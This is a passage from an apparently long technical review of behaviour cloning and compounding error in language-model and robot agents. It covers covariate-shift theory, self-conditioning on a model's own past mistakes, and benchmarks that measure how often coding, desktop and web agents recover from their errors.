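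If $C_{\text{apx}}$ is a small constant, training finds a student nearly as good as the best one. For log-loss cloning, $C_{\text{apx}}$ can provably grow in proportion to $T$, even when no student gives the expert's actions a probability close to zero. On a pass/fail task, this allows the gap in success rate to grow with the square root of $T$. If a student gives some expert actions zero probability, $C_{\text{apx}}$ can be infinite.

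The demonstrations contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator that compares candidate policies on whole trajectories and caps the penalty for any one trajectory, and its $C_{\text{apx}}$ stays constant. In the example, such a cap would favor student A. But the estimator has to search over pairs of policies, which makes it impractical for large models. They also show that $C_{\text{apx}}$ can grow in proportion to $T$ for any method that minimizes a sum of per-turn losses, including some methods that consult the expert during training. They acknowledge that this proof is limited because it uses policies without shared parameters and its best student differs from the expert by an exponentially small amount.

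### Three kinds of covariate shift

Rohatgi and colleagues ask what the student can represent. Spencer and colleagues also ask whether the expert ever visits the states that the student reaches, and they sort imitation problems into three regimes based on the two answers. In the table, $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over, and $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of the student's chance of being in a state to the expert's.

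| Regime | Can the student match the expert? | Does the expert visit the student's states? | Extra cost of cloning, at most | What keeps the extra cost linear in $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | None, with unlimited data | Plain cloning |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | The smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ | The existing demonstrations plus a simulator |
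| Hard | No | No | $T^2\varepsilon$ | An expert who answers in the student's states |

In the middle regime, the demonstrations contain examples of recovery, but too few to have much influence on the student's training. Spencer and colleagues propose running the student in a simulator and weighting each expert example in proportion to how much more often the student visits its state than the expert does. This needs no new expert labels, but it cannot help in states with no examples.

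Developers of coding agents already have the simulator, since they can run the student in a sandboxed copy of the repository as often as needed. The difficulty is the ratio $C$, because an agent's state includes its whole history and the ratios from separate turns therefore multiply. If the student is twice as likely as the expert to make a certain choice at each of 50 turns, it is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as likely to end up with that history. If a state is defined this strictly, nearly every long agent task falls in the hard regime, though a model that treats similar histories alike may do better than this definition suggests.

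The easy regime is surprisingly common in research. Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard control benchmarks with 25 demonstrations each and came close to the expert on nearly all of them. On one simulated walking task, the student's average reward was 5,349, compared with the expert's 5,496. They also repeated experiments in which other researchers had reported poor results from cloning, and often got reasonable performance by using better optimization and different models. Some failures that looked like compounding error may therefore have been due to undertraining. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too easy to reveal compounding error, so good results on them don't show that the problem is unimportant.

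### When the expert has information the student lacks

A clone can also fail because the expert acted on something the clone cannot see. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine argued that clones often mistake a symptom of an expert's action for its cause, and that extra input such as the history can make this worse. The car that keeps braking because it braked a moment ago is an example. Spencer and colleagues reply that the clone in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, so they attribute the failures to limited data or a limited model. They concede that a cause the clone cannot observe would do harm even with unlimited data.

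Many robot policies see only the latest one or two camera frames, predict a series of actions and carry out several of them before looking again. The usual explanation is that making fewer decisions limits compounding error, since the robot has fewer chances to drift. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that the practice mainly makes up for missing memory. For example, a person demonstrating the task may pause before inserting a part, but a robot that sees only two frames cannot tell how long it has already paused.

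One test of this used a simulated task in which a robot arm screws a leg into a table. One scripted expert acted only on what the student could also see. A second version added hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Students of the first expert did best when they looked again after every action. Students of the second expert, and those of a human operator, did best when they carried out several actions before looking again. Those that looked more often tended to hover over the leg and line it up repeatedly without picking it up. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between human and scripted experts.

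Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error on the table-leg task by having students carry out several actions at a time and by adding expert corrections. With only 100 demonstrations, even the students of the fully visible expert did best when carrying out about four actions at a time, which suggests that drift matters when data is scarce. The best number of actions barely changed between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations. Three rounds of expert corrections, with 40 new demonstrations per round, fixed missed insertions but not the endless lining up, because the corrections came from an expert with the same hidden habits.

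Students with more memory generally did better. When a physical robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best student with two frames of memory succeeded in 75% of trials, and the best with eight frames succeeded in 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference could be due to chance, but longer memory had similar benefits in all four simulated tasks. With twelve frames, the best result on the pill task was again 75%, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that longer inputs need more data.

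These experiments mostly measure how often a robot should make a new observation, not what share of its failures comes from drift. They also conflict with Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that carrying out several actions at a time still helped when the expert had no hidden information. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this may be because the dataset was small or because the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only the successful runs of such an expert can make the data look as if they came from an expert with hidden information.

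That second explanation could apply to coding agents too. Suppose an expert has to guess which of two files contains a bug, and rejection sampling removes the runs in which it guessed wrong. In the remaining demonstrations, the expert always opens the right file, as if it had known where the bug was. A student trained on them learns to open a file confidently without learning how to find out which file contains the bug.

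### Exposure bias in text generation

Text-generation researchers had an earlier version of this debate about "exposure bias", the problem that a model trains on correct text but in use has to continue its own. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed replacing some of the correct earlier tokens with the model's own predictions during training, and doing so more often as training went on. The model then trains on flawed input, but its target is still the next token of the original text, which may no longer fit after a wrong word. An expert who saw the flawed text could supply a better target.

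*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that language models given corrupted opening text partly recovered as they went on writing. This is evidence against the assumption that every error leads to more errors. It may not extend to agents, because a wrong edit to a file stays wrong until the agent reverts it, while a story can continue acceptably in many ways after an odd sentence.

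### A small student and a much larger expert

Two of the conditions hold when a developer trains a small coding agent to imitate a large model. Unit tests grade the task once, which limits the total loss, and the agent uses the same weights at every turn.

The small student probably cannot represent the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues describe distilling a powerful model into a weaker one as a typical case of misspecification. Developers can check for this if they have the probabilities that the expert gave to its own tokens. The student's loss on new expert trajectories comes from both the randomness of the expert's choices and the student's failure to match the expert. Developers can use the expert's probabilities to estimate the loss due to randomness and subtract it. If the remainder stops shrinking as they add demonstrations, more of the same data will not close the gap.

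However, a large remainder would not prove that the agent drifts, because the Hellinger distance, like a strict count of $\varepsilon$, includes harmless rewording, which adds up over a long task. If the student's and expert's distributions overlap by 0.95 at each turn, on a scale from 0 to 1, their distributions over whole 50-turn trajectories overlap by only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Foster and colleagues ask whether their distance is a good guide to the real performance of language models.

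The theory does not show which condition matters most for a given agent, so developers have to change one thing at a time. If the student is too small, a larger one should drift less after training on the same demonstrations. If the expert relied on unrecorded reasoning, adding that reasoning to the demonstrations should help, much as longer memory helped the robots. If neither change makes much difference, the demonstrations most likely lack the states the student drifts into.

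## Do cloned language-model agents drift, and why does the drift get worse?

Cloned coding agents end up with histories that differ from their expert's, and the difference grows as a run goes on. It is harder to show that this difference does harm. One reason it might is that a model becomes more likely to err when its context already contains its own errors, as experiments on a much simpler task suggest.

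### The distance between student and expert histories

Lauffer and colleagues compared an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with two students cloned from it, which had 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They picked 10 bugs at random from SWE-smith, a collection of training tasks for coding agents, and generated 50 runs per model. At every turn, they passed the history so far to an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of 4,096 numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Each list is a point, so the histories at a given turn form one cloud of points for each model.

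To measure how far apart the clouds are, they took samples of ten points from each, fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each sample, and computed the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians. With means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$, and the subscripts $S$ for student and $E$ for expert, its usual form is

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_E \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_E - 2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right)$$

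The first term grows as the centers move apart, and the second grows as the clouds differ more in spread or shape. In one dimension the formula reduces to $(\mu_S-\mu_E)^2 + (\sigma_S-\sigma_E)^2$. For two clouds with centers at 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, it gives $9 + 1 = 10$.

The distance dips slightly until about turn 10, climbs steeply until turn 30, and then keeps rising more slowly. The dip may occur because most runs begin by listing files and searching the code, which fills both histories with similar text. Another measure of difference, the KL divergence, showed a similar trend.

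Ten points are too few to estimate a distribution in 4,096 dimensions well, so some of the distance must be sampling noise. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also split the expert's own runs at random and measured the distance between the parts. That distance stayed very low throughout, so noise cannot explain the increase.

A weakness of this baseline is that any other competent agent might look distant by comparison. All the runs used a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its most likely token, so the expert's runs on the same bug probably resembled one another closely. A better baseline would be a different model that fixes these bugs as reliably as Claude but takes a different approach. If its distance from Claude also rose for 30 turns, the students' curve would mostly show a difference in style.

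Some of the rise also comes from the measurement itself. Histories only get longer, so two sound approaches that diverge at turn 8 will share a smaller and smaller fraction of their text. Runs also end at different times, so by turn 50 only unfinished runs are left to compare, and the student's may involve different bugs from the expert's.

The yamllint run from earlier shows that a strong model can easily continue a history no expert would have produced. By turn 29, the student had announced three times, in nearly identical words, that it would look at linter.py to see how the ignore setting works. Claude then took over, read the remaining lines of config.py in two turns, and identified the fault. This run is in the training data because it succeeded, so it cannot show how often such rescues work.

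### Disagreement in the student's own states

Li and colleagues measured what the student does in the states it reaches. They had a student with 4 billion weights attempt 100 tasks, once each. At every token of these runs they compared the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the expert, a larger open-weight model, given the same context $c$. Their measure is the reverse KL divergence

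$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid c)}{\pi_e(v \mid c)}$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. "Reverse" means that the student's probabilities weight the sum, so the measure is large when the student favors a token that the expert considers unlikely. The cloning loss, by contrast, is large when the student gives too little probability to a token the expert chose.

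As training went on, the divergence between cloned students and their expert fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. For students trained on rollouts that mixed student and expert turns, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. The rebound means that a cloned student with more demonstrations agreed less with its expert in the states the student itself reached. It doesn't show that disagreement grows within a run, because the measurements track the amount of training data, not the turn number.

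Li and colleagues attribute the rebound to covariate shift, since the trained student reaches states that expert trajectories do not cover. Overfitting could produce the same curve, because a student that has memorized its demonstrations may disagree with the expert in any new state, including those the expert visits. Plotting the divergence on new expert trajectories as well would help separate the two explanations. If that curve kept falling while the original one rose, covariate shift would be the better explanation. The flat curve for mixed rollouts is already some evidence for covariate shift, though those students also trained on different labels and fresh data at each round.

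This measurement is closer to what the theory needs, since the second theorem of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell depends on the student's error rate in its own states. But an average over tokens can hide an important disagreement. Suppose the student gives linter.py a probability of 0.9 and config.py 0.1, while the expert's probabilities are the other way round. The divergence at that token is

$$0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9} = 0.8\ln 9 \approx 1.76$$

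If the action has 200 tokens and the models agree on the rest, the average is only 0.009. A slight difference in phrasing, spread over all 200 tokens, could easily outweigh it.

The expert's predictions are also an imperfect standard in states it would never have reached. After 29 turns of paging through files, an expert language model may well predict more paging. If the student predicts the same, the divergence between them is low even though the agent is still stuck. A direct measure of harm would be how often the expert succeeds when it takes over the task from each of the student's states.

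### Errors that breed errors in a running sum

The histories could worsen drift because they get longer and because they contain more of the student's mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these effects with a task so simple that it requires no planning or knowledge. They tested general-purpose models, not models cloned from an expert agent, so the results are only indirect evidence about cloned agents.

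Each model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total, without writing any reasoning first. All but the smallest models get the first turn right almost every time. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy per turn were constant, it would be about 95.5%, since $0.955^{15} \approx 0.5$.

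However, the accuracy fell as the turns went by. Sinha and colleagues score a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A wrong total at turn 10 doesn't automatically make turn 11 wrong, so the decline must come from new mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of the model's past answers so that every earlier answer was correct in some histories and a chosen fraction was wrong in others. This let them compare the model's accuracy at turn 100 across histories of the same length and format. With an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the fraction of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

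Larger models handled length better. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. They still got worse as the error rate in the history rose, so size did not remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is to continue text in the way most consistent with what came before. Larger models are better at this, and wrong answers in the history also serve as examples.

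Thinking removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or the models may have treated each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was removed from the context. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

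The second reason would not apply to a cloned agent whose past reasoning stays in its context, as it does for the student models of Lauffer and colleagues. In a related test, Gemma 3 models wrote out their steps and kept them in the history, and planted errors still lowered their accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the main result because the reasoning was artificial and a program inserted the errors. Asking models to check their earlier total at each turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled the context window, and the thinking models sometimes made mistakes in the checks.

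Gemma 3 12B also made fewer mistakes when it saw only its most recent turns, and mistakes fell further as the context window shrank. This works for a running sum because the task requires only the last total and the next word. But a coding agent that lost its first 20 turns would also lose its record of which files it had read and which fixes had failed.

### How a rising error rate compounds

The two-state chain described earlier assumed that the chance of leaving the course is the same at every turn. Self-conditioning breaks that assumption, and a small effect is enough to change how errors grow. Let an agent err on 2% of turns at first, and let each error still in its context add one percentage point to that rate. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If $m_t$ is the expected number of errors after $t$ turns, then

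$$m_t = m_{t-1} + 0.02 + 0.01\,m_{t-1}, \qquad m_t = 2\,(1.01^t - 1)$$

The last column of the table is for an agent that sees only its ten most recent turns.

| Turns | Errors at a constant 2% | Errors with self-conditioning | Errors with a ten-turn window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 12.6 | 4.4 |

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 turns nearly quadruples the number of errors, even though errors in this model don't damage the environment. The window prevents this growth because old errors drop out of it. With a window of ten turns, the error rate levels off at $0.02/0.9$, or about 2.2%.

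An agent can repair every file it broke and still make errors at a higher rate, because its earlier mistakes remain in its context. This could not happen to Pomerleau's driving network, which saw only the current image.

### A wrong value that persists

A follow-up study, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), shows that a history can mislead a model in another way. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write the record's number in the sequence and a few other items, and its answers went back into its context. It numbered every record correctly in all 20 runs on each of two machines.

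Serval then added ten to the count in the model's answer around step 100, before the answer entered the model's context. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false value and was still off by ten when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with a reminder of the last valid count, the model returned to the right value within two steps in every run.

This is not quite self-conditioning, because the one error persisted without producing new ones. After the alteration, the model kept adding one each time, and Sinha and colleagues would score those turns as correct. The task also asked the model to carry the count forward, so relying on the previous line was reasonable. A coding agent could be in a similar position if it wrongly notes at turn 6 that the fault is in linter.py and then reasons correctly from that note for the next 40 turns.

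A single correction was less reliable than a repeated one. In another experiment, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, and the model lost count within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs. When an exact reminder followed the block each time, the model did not lose count in any run. When the reminder came only once, after the first error, five of the 15 runs that needed it never returned to the right count. Eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again.

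The reminders came from a program that always had the true count. An agent has no such program, but it can often consult the environment. For example, it can list the changes made to a repository or rerun the tests, which puts a fresh and accurate record into the context. Serval's results suggest that an agent may have to do this repeatedly.

The ledger also offers a small test of the effect of length. The model had to say whether it had seen each record's code before, and it was less accurate late in the run. To rule out self-conditioning, Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. The error rate still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps before step 200 to 5 in 385 after it on one machine, and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the other. The increase is roughly tenfold, but it rests on five late errors per machine, and the hardest repeats could occur only late in the run.

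### Signs of the same effect in agents

For evidence on more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues searched failed runs, already annotated by other researchers, for cases in which an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier outputs. By their estimate, something like self-conditioning was present in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). These figures are rough, and because the annotations cover only failures, they cannot show how often an agent made such a mistake and went on to succeed. An agent may also repeat an action because it fails to generate a better one.

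Loops are common in cloned coding agents too. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed runs of a 32-billion-parameter student. Of those that ended without a patch, it attributed 58% to loops. After the student trained on 3,000 more expert trajectories, the share was still 50%.

Even in the yamllint loop, some of the context helped. On its first pass through linter.py, the student requested lines 200 to 250 and got an error message, because the file has only 236 lines. On its second pass it requested lines 200 to 236. It had picked up the correct range from its earlier mistake, but it was still repeating the larger mistake of rereading the file.

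None of these studies has repeated the planted-error experiment on an agent before and after cloning, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. Cloning might weaken the link between past and future mistakes, because filtered demonstrations contain few errors and usually show a repair after each one. But an agent trained only on clean histories has little practice at acting correctly after a mistake.

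### When a model's own action looks like evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a more basic reason why a model that predicts an expert well can go wrong when it acts. For example, an expert might face two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trains on records of these games, which show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

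In every record, an expert who knows which of two boxes holds the prize opens that box. The model can't predict which box the expert will open, so it gives each a probability of one half. Once the expert's choice is in its context, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model itself plays, it picks a box at random. Its own choice is now in the context, so it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. It treats its own guess as an informed expert's choice, an error Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

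Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact (where the prize is), $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. A model that treats the action as evidence computes

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the chance that the expert would take this action if $\theta$ were true. It belongs in the formula when the expert acted, because the expert knew $\theta$. When the model acted without knowing $\theta$, the action carries no information about it, and the factor has to go:

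$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action $a$ as an intervention, meaning that the agent chose it. The agent may learn from the action's effects, but it should not treat its own choice of action as evidence.

The difference can be large for a coding agent. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in linter.py or config.py, and the expert in the demonstrations opened the right file 95% of the time. The student guesses and opens linter.py, where it finds code that would be four times as likely if the bug were elsewhere. Correct reasoning gives odds of 1 to 4 that the bug is in linter.py, or a 20% chance. A student that treats its own guess as the expert's multiplies these odds by $0.95/0.05 = 19$ and arrives at 83%. If it opens the file again and learns nothing new, but counts that action as further independent evidence,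 it reaches 99%.

A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but cloning rewards predictions that match the first formula, because the expert took every action in the training data. Rejection sampling can have the same effect even when the expert was guessing, because it keeps the runs in which the guess was right (see the previous section).

Ortega and colleagues note that if the observations reveal $\theta$, both formulas give the same answer and the delusion has little effect. A coding agent can usually find a bug by reading the code and running the tests, so a false belief about its location need not last. How quickly the belief fades depends on how well the student interprets its observations, and the student in the yamllint run did not recognize the faulty lines.

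### Inferring what kind of agent is acting

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to language models in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model that can't determine who wrote a research paper may output "Maxwell" as a guess. The name is then part of its context, and the model may continue writing as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

They also point out that past actions are evidence about who is acting. A model trained on many people's work learns to infer an author's skill from the text so far and to predict the rest accordingly. This may explain self-conditioning. Suppose 95% of authors are careful and get 1% of their answers wrong, while the other 5% are careless and get 30% wrong. After ten answers, Bayes' rule gives the following predictions.

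| Wrong answers among the last ten | Probability that the author is careless | Predicted chance that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 3% |
| 2 | 75% | 23% |
| 3 | 99% | 30% |

These are correct predictions about an unknown author. But if the model uses them to write its own next answer, it imitates a careless author because it has made two or three mistakes. A better predictor would do the same, which fits the finding that larger models also have this problem.

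Douglas and colleagues conclude that neither a larger model nor more of the same data will fix such failures, because the model already predicts its data well. Training the model again on its own actions and their results does help, because its guesses then appear in the data as guesses, along with the failures they lead to.

They illustrate a related problem with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever comes next, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, one in eight plays three diamonds and wins, and one in four starts with a heart and wins. A model that imitates the winners therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time. It chooses its first card as if a random player were going to finish the game, although the model itself would always follow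 a diamond with two more and win.

Keeping only the winning games is a form of rejection sampling. If the model now plays, keeps its own wins and trains on them, it opens with a diamond half the time after one round, two thirds of the time after two and four fifths after three. Each round doubles the odds, because the model learns from its own games that a diamond opening leads to a win when the same model plays the rest of the game. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in the limit, but their experiments cover only small models in simple games.

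## How often do agents recover from their own errors?

How much damage a mistake does depends largely on whether the agent recovers from it. Three studies from October 2026 looked for mistakes in agents' runs and checked what happened next. Their results range from almost no recovery to recovery from about two errors in three, partly because the studies count different things.

Most of the agents in these studies, including Claude, GPT-5, Kimi and Qwen3, are general-purpose models whose training goes well beyond copying an expert's trajectories. Their recovery rates indicate what current agents can do, but they don't isolate the effect of cloning.

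### Ways to count a recovery

Researchers can measure recovery as the share of errors that an agent repairs, the share of faulty trajectories in which it repairs every error, or the share of faulty states from which it still completes the task.

An agent's recovery rate depends on how errors are counted. Suppose an agent makes an error at turn 4 and fixes it at turn 5. At turn 10 it types into the wrong field, then does so four more times without correcting the mistake. If the repeated attempts count as one error, the agent has repaired one error out of two, or 50%. If every faulty turn counts separately, it has repaired one out of six, or 17%. If the whole trajectory counts as one unit, the rate is 0% because the agent never fixed the second error.

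Completing the task from a faulty state is a harder test, because the agent has to repair the damage and then do the rest of the work, which it might have failed at even without the error.

### Errors in desktop and web tasks

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents ReInBench, a dataset of 1,403 errors from 1,259 trajectories. Most trajectories come from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications and browsers. The rest come from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

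For each error, the researchers wrote down an observable condition that would show the error was gone, then recorded the first turn that met this condition. In one flight search, the agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at turn 3 and typed "SEA" there at turn 4. It noticed the problem at turn 5 and reopened the airline's site at turn 8 to resume the search. Recovery refers only to the local error, so an agent can recover and still fail the task.

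Agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors on OSWorld and 32.8% of those on the web tasks. The table breaks this down by model, and the figures per trajectory are calculated from the dataset's totals.

| Model | Tasks | Errors per trajectory | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OSWorld | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
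| Kimi K2.5 | OSWorld | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Online-Mind2Web | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left a third as many errors unrepaired as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made about half as many errors (a lower $q$ in the two-state chain) and repaired a larger share of them (a higher $r$). The tasks don't explain the difference in repair, because on tasks where all three OSWorld models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%.

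The gap between OSWorld and the web tasks is harder to interpret because the web agent used a different model and harness. Its records also lack screenshots, so annotators had less evidence for confirming a repair.

The median repair came two turns after the error on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48 turns respectively. Agents usually showed that they had noticed an error about one turn after making it, and the time from then to the repair varied more. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent gave no identifiable sign of noticing. For example, it might stop switching between two product pages and pick the right product.

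These figures do not fit a constant chance of recovery. On OSWorld, agents repaired about 27% of all errors within two turns, which matches a return probability of 0.15 per turn. At that rate they would have repaired 96% within 20 turns, but they never repaired 45%. Some of those errors probably came too late in a run to fix. A likelier explanation for most of them is that agents can fix some errors almost at once but have little chance of fixing others.

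Duan and colleagues found that an agent's recovery can be partly predicted when the error occurs. They trained a predictor on the task's goal and up to five turns of the run, ending with the error. It was correct for 74% to 77% of test errors, depending on the model. Always predicting recovery would have been correct for 56% to 67%.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether repairing one error helps with later ones. After a repair, agents fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what worked. If so, a repaired mistake in the context serves as an example of repair, which would be a useful counterpart to self-conditioning. But an error counts as same-type only if the agent has already repaired one like it, so that group is weighted toward types of error the agent can handle. A fair comparison would also need errors that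 followed an unrepaired error of the same type.

In the 727 trajectories with at least one error, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Partial repair may look useless because trajectories in that group have at least two errors, while those with no repairs may have only one. Easy tasks could also raise both repair and completion rates. The 20.6% completion rate shows that some unrepaired errors did not prevent completion.

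### Recovery in a smaller model

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, found much less recovery in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They tested it on two benchmarks before training it with a new reinforcement-learning method. In τ²-bench, the agent serves simulated customers and has to follow a company's rules. In BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn, it calls functions to carry out a series of requests. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged which turns were faulty and whether the agent later corrected them.

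| | BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with an error | 79.4% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Turns that were faulty | 16.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Faulty turns later repaired | 19.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| Faulty trajectories with every error repaired | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.2% |

The τ²-bench figure is only 3.4% because it is hard to repair every error in a run that has several. If the agent repaired each faulty turn independently with a probability of 0.175, it would repair both turns in a run with two faulty ones 3.1% of the time.

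Different definitions explain part of the gap between this study and ReInBench. Li and Cai counted every faulty turn, so a long loop adds many errors to the total, whereas ReInBench treats repeated failed attempts before a repair as one error. Li and Cai also told the judge to accept a repair only if the agent took remedial action and the record confirmed that it worked. ReInBench accepts recoveries even when the agent shows no sign of having noticed the error. Excluding those would lower its overall rate from 51.7% to 39.4%, still about twice the rate for Qwen3-8B. The rest of the gap could come from the model, the tasks or the way errors were counted.

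One run that Li and Cai print meets the strict standard. The agent had to set a budget limit in dollars equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. It requested the conversion and, in the same turn, set the limit to 20,000 before seeing the result. In its reasoning at the next turn, the agent identified the mistake, and it changed the limit to 2,857.14.

### Putting agents back into their own failures

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery more directly by returning agents to states where they had already gone wrong. The researchers ran six agents on long tasks in a simulated personal desktop with up to 17 applications, including a bank, an email service and a grocery store. Human annotators then examined 619 failed runs on 100 tasks.

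For each failure, they located the root cause, which is the earliest action that the agent never undid and before which it could still have completed the task. They repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, then replayed the run to the root cause or to a point 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 turns after it. This distance is the takeover depth. The same agent continued from there with the recorded history and up to 100 more turns, without being told that anything was wrong. Unlike in an expert takeover, the agent inherits its own failure.

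The procedure produced 2,250 faulty states. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent noticed a problem with the earlier work, then the percentage in which it completed the task. The last column gives the completion rate from a clean start on the shorter tasks that the researchers used to build the long ones.

| Agent | 0 turns | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | Clean start |
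|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 | 68.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 | 66.9 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 | 18.1 |
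| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.8 / 1.2 | 21.4 / 0.0 | 23.9 / 0.0 | 18.5 / 0.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 15.6 / 0.0 | 9.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 26.1 / 0.9 | 20.4 / 0.0 | 22.4 / 0.0 | 14.1 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 0.0 | 5.1 |

The agents noticed a problem in at most 44.0% of cases and completed at most 25.5% of the tasks. These rates are not comparable with the 54.8% from ReInBench, because the test includes only errors that the agent has already failed at least once to repair on its own.

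The completion rates are also hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues describe them in two ways. They define these Pass@3 scores as success in at least one of three runs, but in their appendix they describe the same scores as completion in all three. Their other results fit the appendix better. Averaged over the six agents, a single run succeeded 15.6% of the time if the agent had noticed the error and 12.2% if it had not, yet the average Pass@3 score is at most 10.2% at any depth. An agent cannot succeed less often in three attempts than in one, so the scores probably understate how often an agent would succeed at least once.

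Based on the same averages, noticing an error seems to help only a little. Agents often identified a problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it. The measurement may also understate the benefit. A language model judged whether the agent questioned the earlier work in its first three passages of reasoning, so an agent that caught the mistake later counted as unaware. An agent that noticed any problem with the earlier work counted as aware, even if that problem was not the one that mattered.

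Agents that were better at ordinary tasks were not reliably better at noticing their own errors. Kimi-K3 completed two thirds of the tasks from a clean start but never noticed more than 18.5% of its own errors, and at most depths it noticed fewer than the three weakest agents did.

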